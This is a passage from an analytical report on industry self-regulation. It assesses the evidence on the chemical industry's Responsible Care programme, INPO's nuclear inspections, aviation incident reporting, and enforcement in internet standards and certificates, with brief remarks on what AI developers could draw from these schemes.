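Responsible Care may have prevented accidents without reducing pollution because firms had a stronger financial incentive to prevent accidents. An explosion happens at a known place and time, and its victims can sue. It also raises the firm's insurance costs and lowers its share price. The harm from routine emissions is spread over many people, who can rarely trace an illness to one plant. Firms could also legally release many of the chemicals in the emissions data, so they gained little financially from cutting those emissions.

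The costs differed too, because extra attention from managers could prevent accidents fairly cheaply, whereas a large cut in pollution usually required new equipment or a redesigned process. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the programme made senior managers pay more attention to safety. Chief executives had to sign the yearly reports, and at regional meetings the chief executives of leading firms pressed those whose firms lagged behind. Plants also had to audit their own safety, and workers had good reason to cooperate because they were the most likely to get hurt.

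This explains why pollution might not fall, but not why it would rise. Moral hazard is one possible reason, if membership reassured regulators and campaigners.

The effect on accidents may also have been temporary. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference between members and non-members. They suggest that the programme helped only early on, or that the rest of the industry caught up. In 1992, OSHA had introduced a standard for preventing chemical accidents that applied to both groups.

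### What outside auditors changed

By the late 1990s, industry leaders were openly admitting that the programme had disappointed them. In June 2002, the association approved compulsory third-party certification. Starting in 2005, members had to obtain certificates, with the first round due by the end of 2007 and renewals every three years. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme.

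The switch allows a fairly good test of outside auditing, because the same firms had previously assessed themselves. Researchers can measure how members' performance changed after 2005 and subtract the change at non-members' plants over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions in any of several models. An early draft of the study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) had found that members' emissions fell after certification became compulsory. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity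 of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies tried to correct for firms' choice to join.

The most likely reason is that the auditors were certifying management practices. A firm that sets its own targets can have its procedures in order and still emit as much as before, and even a strict and honest auditor would have to pass it. King and Lenox had called for informed outsiders who could punish firms as well as inspect them. Certification brought in outside inspectors, but the most the association could do to a firm without a certificate was end its membership.

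For accidents, Li and colleagues offer a different explanation: plants already had their own good reasons to follow the safety rules. The reform's timing may also hide some of its effect. Members knew from 2002 that the auditors were coming, and any improvements they made before 2005 would count in their earlier record.

Certification seems to have done better elsewhere. Li and colleagues (2014) cite several studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, reduced their pollution. But those plants had mostly sought certification voluntarily, whereas Responsible Care required it of every member. Plants that volunteer for an audit may be the ones that were already planning to improve, so these studies don't prove that auditing reduced pollution.

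Government inspectors appear to have trusted members more than this evidence justifies. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief*, studied OSHA's planned inspections, the only kind that a plant's current performance does not trigger. Members received fewer of these than non-members, and the inspections may have been more lenient. The difference was too small to lower a member's overall chance of an inspection. A private programme can still leave the public less protected if the government relaxes its own checks in return for private ones that change little.

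### The industry's own figures

The industry has long cited its record as evidence that Responsible Care works. By 1999, members of the Canadian association had cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent from the 1992 level, even though their output had grown. Moffet and colleagues note that legal limits, compulsory reporting and a separate government programme contributed to the fall. Association members and outside observers agreed that Responsible Care had helped to spread the cuts beyond a few leading firms. This is plausible, but nobody can say how much it helped without a group of non-members for comparison.

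When Lenox's findings drew press attention in the United States, the trade association replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification (The Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The association also mentioned praise for Responsible Care at that year's United Nations summit in Johannesburg. Neither the reforms nor the praise shows that members had outperformed other firms in the 1990s.

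The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that members' rate of recordable injuries and illnesses has fallen by more than 26 percent since 2017. The association describes its members as five times safer than manufacturing and three times safer than the chemical industry overall.

The comparison with other chemical companies is more useful, but it does not adjust for differences in size or type of work. In the study of accidents between 1988 and 2001, members looked more dangerous than non-members until the researchers adjusted for such differences. Everyday injuries are also a poor guide to the risk of a disaster, because a plant can prevent most cuts and falls while neglecting the equipment that contains toxic gas. On leaks, fires and explosions, the association reports "strong performance"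 but gives no number.

The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) gives most of its environmental figures as emissions intensity, which is emissions relative to output. Since 2017 members have reduced the intensity of their sulphur oxide emissions by 39 percent and of their greenhouse gas emissions by 14 percent. Intensity can fall while total emissions rise if output grows fast enough. Emissions of hazardous air pollutants fell by 6 percent, or less than 1 percent a year, and the association does not describe this figure as an intensity.

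Nearly 1,200 members' plants now undergo third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The programme may have improved since its early rounds of certification, but the independent studies of certification use data only up to 2010, so they cannot confirm or rule out a later improvement.

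## Inspection by peers: nuclear power and aviation

The chemical industry's auditors mostly certified management procedures, but inspectors in the US nuclear power industry also watch people work. Many of these inspectors hold jobs at other companies' plants similar to the ones they observe. They visit on behalf of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which nuclear utilities founded in 1979 after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission on the accident helped persuade the utilities that the industry should police itself.

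The utilities already had a financial stake in one another's safety. A 1975 change in federal law required every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant cost more than the owner's insurance covered. Even so, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out, they created no effective self-regulatory body until after a major accident.

### How an INPO inspection works

INPO has a yearly budget of about $110 million, mainly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, some on loan from utilities. It expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025, according to the chapter it wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

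Each plant receives a visit about every two years. For a full review, 18 to 25 specialists have traditionally covered everything from maintenance and chemistry to fire protection. They study the plant's data, watch its staff at work and test control room crews on simulated emergencies. They compare what they see with written standards that often go beyond federal requirements. Plants also receive a smaller visit between full reviews, and the team sent to a well-run plant may have only four people.

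The team gives the plant a score from 1 (the best) to 5, and the utility's chief executive hears the results at a closing meeting. The inspectors often add hunches they can't fully document, so the company can deal with a problem before it affects the plant's performance. INPO later checks that the company has corrected the faults.

Between visits, INPO's analysts track data that every plant sends monthly and pay more attention to plants whose performance seems to be declining. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that just under 70 percent of the plants INPO oversees are in the group that needs the least attention. INPO wants to raise that share to 90 percent by 2030.

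Members must keep INPO's reports confidential, but their chief executives discuss the plant evaluations with one another. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the executives meet several times a year and must attend when the evaluations are discussed. The chairman of American Electric Power told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

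If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. Suspension would hurt a utility far more than leaving a trade association hurts a chemical company, because only INPO members can buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned jointly by the utilities. NEIL also receives INPO's evaluation reports and uses them in setting premiums. Insurance alone had not been enough, since operators already had liability cover from a different insurer when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

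The NRC checks whether plants comply with federal rules, and it can order a reactor to shut down or revoke its licence. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule, it tells the owner and then makes sure the NRC receives a report of the breach. The NRC also uses operating data that INPO collects, and it accepts INPO's accreditation of training programmes as meeting its own training rule. A five-member panel decides on accreditation, and three of its members come from outside the nuclear utilities.

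### Peach Bottom

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a study of the nuclear industry's reforms after Three Mile Island, presents the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. One of his cases is Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's account of the case is unusually well documented because its president, Zack Pate, set it out in a letter to the company's board in January 1988. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

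In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence that the plant's performance was declining. They told the company's leaders that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and that the plant's managers expected head office to overrule them if they tried. A year later the inspectors returned earlier than normal and gave the plant a 5, the lowest score. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, counts 431 shortcomings in that inspection, 141 of them about staff performance. In January 1986 Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low".

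The NRC was worried too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 after a series of operator errors, and it criticised the managers' defensive attitude in a report that month. In November the NRC's chairman met Everett privately. INPO found some improvement and raised the plant's score to 4 that autumn.

Neither body had discovered how badly the operators were behaving. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers complained to managers about the operators' conduct, and when that failed they went to the NRC. Its investigators confirmed that operators had slept on duty and had at times left the control room area unattended (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut the plant down. Witnesses later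 interviewed by the company described video games, rubber band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

The company removed the plant manager and the shift supervisors but held nobody at head office responsible, although INPO thought head office was the main problem. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that any improvements were unlikely to last without fundamental changes there. The NRC also rejected the company's claim that the problem was local. In September INPO's inspectors put the plant back in the lowest category. When they presented their findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

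Pate sent his letter of 11 January 1988 to the chairman of the board committee, with copies for every director. He described the operators' behaviour as "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He warned that operators across the country would see their colleagues at Peach Bottom as scapegoats if no senior manager was held accountable. Pate asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

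Three Mile Island Alert reports that Austin resigned on 3 February. Two weeks later, according to an NRC (1988) notice, another utility lent its head of nuclear operations to run the company's reactors. In March the Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) announced a new president, who would also replace Everett as chief executive when he retired the next month. Everett resigned from the board in October. In August the NRC fined the company $1.25 million, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) called the largest fine in the agency's history.

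*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Rees for the claim that INPO "orchestrated" the firing of the company's two top executives by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The letter was hardly a leak, since INPO openly asked the company to pass it on. The NRC also already knew about many of the problems, and Austin told it that the letter raised no new substantive issues. INPO's main contribution was to tell the directors, who could replace the company's leaders, that other operators blamed those leaders for the plant's troubles.

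The letter probably contributed to the departures, which followed soon after it. But by then the plant had been idle for nine months and could not reopen without the NRC's permission. While it was still running, more than two years of private warnings from INPO had failed to produce lasting change. The General Electric engineers exposed the operators' behaviour, the NRC stopped the plant, and INPO then helped shift the dispute from the operators to the people in charge.

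### Better performance and a near miss

US reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began its work. In 1980 they generated a little under 60 percent of the electricity they would have produced at full power all year, and since the early 2000s they have generated about 90 percent. INPO reports in its chapter of the NRC report that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer over the past decade and that safety systems have become more dependable. High output doesn't prove that a plant is safe, since a company could raise it by putting off repairs. But a reactor that seldom breaks down gives its operators fewer emergencies to handle.

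INPO's share of the improvement is hard to measure because every US nuclear utility belongs to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because much else changed over the same period. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits INPO, the utilities' own safety culture, and the NRC, including the NRC's decision to concentrate on the most serious risks.

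There is some evidence that government scrutiny improved safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares US reactors by how long regulators spent reviewing them before granting an operating licence. Reactors whose reviews took 10 percent longer later had about 4 percent fewer reportable safety events a month. The result held when the study controlled for many other differences between reactors. It doesn't rule out an effect from INPO, but it is a reason not to give INPO all the credit.

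In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still contained the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had developed over several years, giving inspectors more than one chance to notice it.

Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, attributes the near miss to failures at INPO as well as at the NRC and the plant's owner. INPO's standards are stricter than the NRC's, so a plant that breaks federal rules must already have fallen below INPO's standards. Lochbaum argues that if INPO's enforcement worked, it would correct the decline before the plant reached that point. He also mentions long shutdowns and recoveries at other plants.

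This is a demanding test, because INPO could stop most declines and still miss a few. But Davis-Besse shows that two layers of inspection can fail together. An INPO executive told Gallier that the NRC gains confidence from knowing INPO is working on a problem. If so, the second check adds less protection than it seems to. In 2003, INPO began sending specialists to look for this kind of leak and corrosion.

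### The case for secrecy

Managers who expect an inspection report to reach journalists or an injured worker's lawyer have a reason to show inspectors as little as possible. INPO therefore expects members to keep its reports out of lawsuits and not to use them for competitive advantage. Privacy also lets inspectors be blunt, which is hard in a document that might move a company's share price.

Privacy made the inspectors at Peach Bottom candid, but the company was still not candid with them. Its chief operating officer strongly resisted letting INPO see the interviews about sleeping operators, and gave way only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. The company had also never given INPO a full account of the misconduct, even though INPO's reports were confidential.

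Because INPO's scores were secret, the plant's neighbours couldn't know that it had received the lowest one. The secrecy also makes INPO hard to judge. If scores improve, an outsider can't tell whether the plants have become safer or the inspectors more lenient. The public hears about failures such as Davis-Besse but not about accidents that a private warning may have prevented, so neither INPO's supporters nor its critics can tell how often it succeeds.

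Fear for their shared reputation can also encourage the utilities to hide problems. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the company that built the reactor, and damaging information about both began to emerge. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that the two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid further publicity.

Unlike the public, the NRC receives some of INPO's data and may watch evaluations if the plant's owner agrees. It also runs its own inspections, so it doesn't have to rely on INPO's account of a plant's condition. Without an independent regulator, the case for secret inspections would be much weaker, because nobody outside the industry could check them.

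### Sharing safety reports in aviation

Aviation protects the people who report mistakes but publishes more of what they reveal. European law requires certain safety incidents to be reported, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how organisations and authorities exchange the information. The United States has both compulsory and voluntary reporting, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares nine industries. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System, so pilots can admit a mistake without reporting it directly to the regulator.

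Individual reports stay confidential, but any pilot can read the system's database and safety bulletins, according to CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. INPO shares its lessons mainly with members. Publishing lessons widely matters for people outside the large companies, such as private pilots, who face many of the same hazards.

Pooling reports helps because serious accidents are rare. Suppose ten airlines each have one near miss in a year while approaching the same airport. Each might put it down to chance, but someone who sees all ten reports would suspect a problem with the approach. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together industry, labour and government, uses shared data to look for such patterns before anyone dies. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* puts the risk of dying on an airline flight at less than 1 in 98 million and suggests a similar group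 for AI companies.

We can't tell from the low death rate how much data sharing contributed, because aircraft, training and regulation improved too. Reporting also depends on people noticing a problem and wanting others to know about it. It would probably have done little at Peach Bottom, where the operators had strong reasons to hide that they were sleeping on duty. The General Electric engineers reported them partly because they were outsiders working the same shift.

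### Whether AI developers could copy these schemes

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. It argues that voluntary schemes can use AI developers' expertise and resources to reduce emerging risks without overburdening the companies. Five of its recommendations are for industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two are for national regulators, so it gives government a role even in voluntary schemes.

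Their evidence includes accident statistics, case histories and expert assessments. But they chose two industries in which consortia had been important in improving safety, so their study can't show how often consortia succeed. INPO's inspectors also had more information and backing than the chemical industry's visiting reviewers, including detailed operating data, an insurer that required membership and a regulator that could close a plant.

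*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* points to two further differences. AI systems' abilities change quickly, so an inspection before release may soon be out of date. There is also less agreement about what to test in an AI system than about what makes an aircraft fit to fly. INPO can compare a reactor with decades of records from similar ones, but an inspector of a new AI model may not know which failures to look for.

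Competition could be an obstacle too. Most of the utilities that founded INPO were local monopolies at the time, so sharing operating experience seldom helped a rival win their customers. INPO now has to deal with new reactor companies that compete for investors and guard their designs. Gallier reports that INPO is drawing up non-disclosure agreements with some of them just so that they can talk.

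## Consensus rules and gatekeepers: internet standards

Unlike the nuclear industry's inspectors, who work in private for companies that once had little reason to compete, internet standards bodies work mostly in public and include many people employed by direct competitors. Most of these bodies can't punish anyone, but their technical standards spread because a product that ignores them can't communicate with everyone else's. Rules that protect privacy or security against a firm's interests have needed a gatekeeper to enforce them, such as a browser maker that refuses to deal with firms that break them.

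### How the IETF makes a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes many of the rules by which computers exchange data, such as those for routing traffic and assigning network addresses. It has no members, and anyone can join a mailing list or register for a meeting. People take part as individuals, even if a company pays them to be there. The IETF says that more than 7,000 people contribute in a typical year and that it does not "control, or even patrol" the internet.

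A standard begins as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can write and post publicly. If an IETF committee, called a working group, adopts the draft, the group's participants revise it, mostly by email. When the chair decides that the group has reached "rough consensus", the draft goes to a board of about twenty experienced participants, who review it and invite comments from the whole IETF. If they are satisfied, the draft becomes an RFC ("Request for Comments"), the IETF's name for its finished documents.

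Under rough consensus, one stubborn person can't stop the process, and a majority can't simply outvote a minority (Resnick 2014, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*). The chair has to judge whether the group has seriously considered each technical objection and has a good answer to it. For example, someone may object that protocol X is clumsier than protocol Y. The others may agree but still choose X because they already have working code like it, and an untested design might not work with existing products. The chair can then declare rough consensus over the objection, and the objector can appeal.

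To gauge opinion, chairs sometimes ask each side to hum instead of raising hands. According to Resnick, a proposal may lack rough consensus even when a hundred people favour it and five object, and may have it when those numbers are reversed. A company therefore gains less by filling a meeting with its employees than it would under majority rule. But the system depends heavily on the chair's judgement, and Resnick warned that many IETF decisions had become hard to distinguish from votes.

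The IETF also gives weight to "running code", meaning experience with products that use the design. Adoption of its published standards is voluntary, and many RFCs never come into wide use (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021, *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*). Those that do are mostly technical standards, comparable to the shape of an electric plug.

### How commercial stakes slowed the committees

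Companies have more reason than researchers to fight over a standard, because the firm whose design is chosen may earn licence fees or reach the market first. Until 1991, US government rules prohibited commercial use of the internet, and most early IETF participants were academic and government researchers. About half of participants came from the private sector in 1993, and more than 80 percent did by 2001.

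*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, final version 2012) measured what this change did to the committees. Simcoe starts with a model in which each firm sponsors a proposal and any firm can block agreement. Some delay is useful because the proposals improve over time. The firms wait too long only if the winner gains something extra and can't cheaply compensate the losers, for example by licensing its patents on generous terms. IETF custom discourages some of these bargains. Resnick objects to "horse-trading", in which two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal, because it leaves both problems unsolved.

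Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups submitted between 1993 and 2003. He measured each group's commercial involvement by the share of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Slow groups might have had harder problems or less efficient chairs, so he compared each group's standards drafts with its informational and experimental documents. These go through the same review, but the IETF doesn't endorse them as standards, so rivals have little reason to delay them.

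Standards took 774 days on average, compared with 595 for the other published documents. The gap widened by 7.8 days for each percentage-point rise in the commercial share. That share rose by about 30 points over the period, so Simcoe estimates that commercialisation added roughly eight months to the time a typical standard took.

About 40% of that widening came from the other documents, which took less time as the commercial share rose. Standards slowed by about 4.5 days per point, or four and a half months in total. The eight-month figure is right only if standards would have sped up as the other documents did without the conflict. Simcoe's alternative calculations gave between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

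The delays were longest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies had the most new technology to protect. Drafts with academic or non-profit authors also took three to six months longer, possibly because these authors had less to bargain with.

A slower standard isn't necessarily a worse one, and Simcoe did not measure whether users lost by waiting. McQuistin and colleagues found that the IETF has since slowed further, with the average time from first draft to publication rising from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. In an independent study of a sample of documents from 2018, Christian Huitema found that they took 3 years and 4 months on average, including 2 years and 10 months in working groups. Commercial conflict may not be the main cause of the slowdown, because newer standards also contain more requirements and depend on more earlier documents.

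These were disputes over who would gain from a standard that nearly everyone wanted. It is harder to agree on a rule when every version of it would cost some participants money.

### Do Not Track

Advertising companies follow people from one website to another because they can charge more for adverts that match a person's interests. In 2007, ten US consumer groups proposed a national Do Not Track list, modeled on the Do Not Call list that blocks telephone sales calls. It would have listed the advertisers' tracking servers so that browsers could block them. Browser makers later turned the idea into a simpler setting. When a user switched it on, the browser added a short line to every request, asking the website not to track that user.

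The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, set up a working group on the signal in 2011. Unlike the IETF, the W3C has fee-paying member organisations. Its groups publish successive drafts, and a specification becomes an official W3C Recommendation only after developers have shown they can build working products from it.

The group worked on two documents. One was a technical standard that defined the format of the signal. The other defined what a website had to do when it received the signal. This was effectively a safety norm, because it would protect users at the advertisers' expense.

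At first the industry seemed willing. At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade associations, said it expected to add browser signals to its privacy programme within nine months. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was also pressing for an enforceable system that covered everyone who tracked users.

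The argument over how long companies could keep detailed browsing records shows why agreement was difficult. According to the W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), industry representatives said they needed the records for years to detect fraud, for one year to prove they had delivered adverts, and for up to seven years for accounting. The body that set the one-year rule said it had granted exemptions for privacy, but the working group couldn't agree to rely on them. Consumer advocates doubted that a signal with so many exceptions would reduce tracking much.

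In July 2013 the group's two chairs rejected the DAA's proposed text as the basis for further work. The DAA left in September, complaining that after two years the group had not even defined "tracking". In its letter, the DAA accused Peter Swire, who had recently stepped down as co-chair, of abandoning the W3C's normal procedure. Swire (2013) replied that the group had spent more time on the DAA's proposals than on any others. He no longer saw a workable path to a standard that both sides would actively support. Jonathan Mayer, one of the most prominent privacy advocates in the group, had already resigned for much the same reason.

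Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, interviewed participants and found many procedural faults, including vague rules on who could take part and fees that favoured richer organisations. They also suggest that Microsoft may have caused the process to fail in 2012 by announcing that its browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers could accept a request from a small minority of users, but a default might have covered everyone who used the browser. The group did agree that browsers should send the signal only if the user had chosen it.

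Better procedures would probably not have saved the standard. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because, as Jia (2019) announced, "adoption has not proceeded". The final document, Fielding and Singer's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), specifies the signal's format in detail but not what a website must do on receiving it. A site could ignore the signal without losing visitors, and users could not easily tell if it had.

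California has since added the legal obligation that Do Not Track lacked. Its privacy law requires businesses to honour signals that opt a person out of the sale or sharing of their data, and from 1 January 2027 browsers must offer a setting that sends one. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians* attributes the failure of Do Not Track to a lack of regulation. The comparison isn't exact, because the California signal wouldn't stop a company from collecting data for its own use. But the two signals work in much the same way, and companies face a penalty only for ignoring California's.

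### The dispute over TLS 1.3

The W3C group failed partly because its opponents could hold out indefinitely. In an IETF dispute a few years later, delay worked against the firms that objected to a security rule, because they were the ones asking for a change.

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In older versions, a browser could use the server's long-term key to protect the secret for each session. Anyone with a copy of that key could decrypt all of those sessions, including recordings made years earlier. Some banks relied on this to monitor traffic in their own data centres, so they could trace faults and detect fraud. Version 1.3 removed the option. The two computers now create fresh keys for each connection, so a thief who steals the long-term key can't read old recordings.

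In 2016 a US financial industry group asked the IETF's working group to keep the older method. One well-known cryptographer replied with a flat no because the working group was trying to make the internet more secure. Supporters of monitoring submitted new drafts in 2017, but these did not win rough consensus, and the IETF published TLS 1.3 without them in August 2018.

A few months later ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, published a variant in which a server keeps reusing a key it shares with monitoring equipment. ETSI called it Enterprise TLS, then renamed it after the IETF objected. Ordinary browsers can connect to a server that uses the variant, and the people using them may never notice the difference.

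The IETF thus protected the text of its own standard, which matters because browser makers build their products from it. But it could not stop banks from weakening the encryption on their own servers. A firm that dislikes one standards body's decision can also often find another body that will help.

### How browser makers police web certificates

Browsers can refuse to connect to a website, and since 2011 their makers have used this power to enforce industry-wide security rules for certificates, the digital files that websites use to prove their identity.

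When someone visits their bank's website, the browser must verify that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank. A certificate links the key to the bank's web address. A company called a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the address, then signs the certificate. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, each keep a list of the authorities they trust. If a certificate doesn't trace back to an authority on the browser's list, the browser shows a warning page that scares most visitors away.

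Almost any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any address, so a careless authority in one country can expose users of a bank in another, even if the bank bought its certificate elsewhere. Careful checks cost the authority money and mostly protect people who aren't its customers, so authorities are tempted to skimp on them, as with any other safety norm.

Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, founded in 2005. The forum can't fine anyone, but browser makers require authorities to follow its rules and pass regular third-party audits. Each browser maker decides for itself whether to stop trusting an authority that fails. Customers have little reason to buy certificates from an authority that the main browsers don't trust.

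DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits, went out of business within weeks of losing browser makers' trust. Hackers broke into its systems in the summer of 2011 and issued themselves a certificate for Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and cancelled the false certificates it found, but did not warn the browser makers. In late August a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the keys Google used. Browser makers began removing DigiNotar within days, and it was bankrupt by 20 September. Investigators later counted 531 false certificates and found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran, had encountered the one for Google.

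Symantec was much harder to remove because, by Google's count, it had issued nearly a third of all valid certificates in 2015. In March 2017 Google's engineers accused it of failing to supervise partner companies that issued certificates in its name. They said at least 30,000 certificates were suspect, while Symantec said only 127 were faulty. After months of public argument, Google decided to withdraw trust from Symantec's old certificates in stages, ending in October 2018. Meanwhile, Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake of about 30 percent in DigiCert. Symantec still had to leave the market, but its size delayed its removal by a year and a half and helped it get a good price.

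Entrust lost browsers' trust in 2024 without any known attack. It had issued thousands of certificates that broke the forum's rules on format, then failed to cancel them by the deadline because doing so would inconvenience its customers. In June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn, citing a pattern of broken promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple followed. Existing certificates kept working until they expired. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo, in early 2025.

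Mistakes are unusually easy to detect in this industry. Since 2018 Chrome has required authorities to record new certificates in public logs, which anyone can search. An authority that issues a badly formed certificate is therefore likely to be caught, and it can lose its whole business as punishment. But the logs show only faults that appear in the certificates, and would not have shown how poorly DigiNotar protected its computers.

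### When Apple overrode a vote

The forum's formal rules give certificate authorities considerable power. A proposal passes only if it has the support of at least two-thirds of the authorities that vote and more than half of the browser makers. But this power was of little use to the authorities in the dispute over how long a certificate should last.

Short lifetimes improve security because a stolen key, or a certificate whose website has changed hands, stops working sooner. They also force website owners to renew more often, and the owners complain to the authorities. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum lifetime from 825 days to 398. Every browser maker that voted supported the proposal, but it failed because most authorities opposed it.

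In February 2020 Apple announced that its products would reject any certificate issued from 1 September that lasted longer than 398 days. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the forum then wrote it into its rules. No authority could sensibly sell a certificate that failed on every iPhone. In effect, Apple had turned a safety norm into something like a plug standard, because a certificate that broke the rule didn't work and nobody had to decide whether to punish the authority that issued it.

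When Apple proposed a much deeper cut in 2025, no authority voted against it.

| Vote | Proposed maximum lifetime | Certificate authorities | Browser makers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 398 days | 11 for, 20 against, 2 abstaining | 7 for | Failed |
| 2025 | 47 days by 2029 | 25 for, 5 abstaining | 4 for | Passed |

The certificate authorities knew by 2025 that browser makers could limit certificate lifetimes without them, and a vote at least gave them some influence over the timetable. Shorter lifetimes had also become easier to manage, because many websites now renew their certificates automatically. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, had issued free 90-day certificates this way for years. The vote alone can't show how much of the change came from pressure and how much from better tools.

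The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, when a website will need about eight certificates a year.

### Security rules for card payments

Card networks similarly enforce security rules through contracts. Merchants hold card data that thieves can use to defraud other people, and a merchant that saves money on security doesn't bear all of the resulting losses. In 2006, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded a council to maintain a common security standard, PCI DSS. It requires merchants, for example, to encrypt stored card numbers and never to keep the three-digit security code after a payment has gone through.

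The council writes the standard but leaves enforcement to the card networks. When a merchant breaks the standard, the network charges the bank that handles the merchant's card payments, and the bank recovers the money from the merchant under their contract. In the worst case, the merchant can no longer take cards, which few shops could survive. Because the rules are enforced through contracts, they are binding without a general law.

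Compliance checking is the weak point. The largest merchants undergo a yearly assessment, often by an outside firm they choose and pay, while small ones mostly assess themselves by questionnaire. Target, a US retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013, weeks before thieves began stealing data on about 40 million cards. Heartland, a payment processor, had also passed before its 2008 breach, one of the largest card thefts on record.

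After the Heartland theft, a Visa executive said that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of a breach. This may only mean that investigators who look hard enough after a theft can always find a broken rule. If every theft is blamed on non-compliance, no theft can count as evidence against the standard. The contracts give merchants a strong reason to pass the assessment, but they don't guarantee that passing makes card data safe.

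### Who checks the gatekeeper

When a browser maker removes a certificate authority from its trusted list, it investigates the case, makes the decision and enforces it, and no outside body hears appeals. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it judges its competitors. The burden of stricter rules falls mostly on certificate authorities and website owners, while the browser maker gets a safer product.

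Openness provides some protection against abuse. Mozilla debates the removal of authorities on a public mailing list, and outsiders can check the evidence in the certificate logs. The other browser makers decide for themselves, so they might still trust an authority that one of them removes unfairly. This protection is weaker when Google removes an authority, because Chrome accounts for about two-thirds of web browsing. Browser makers also have a reason for restraint, because users may switch browsers if too many websites stop working.

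Merchants have less to rely on, since the card networks don't justify their decisions in public. Genesco, a US shoe retailer, had to sue Visa in 2013 to try to recover more than $13 million that Visa had charged Genesco's banks after a theft of card data. A small shop could hardly afford such a lawsuit.

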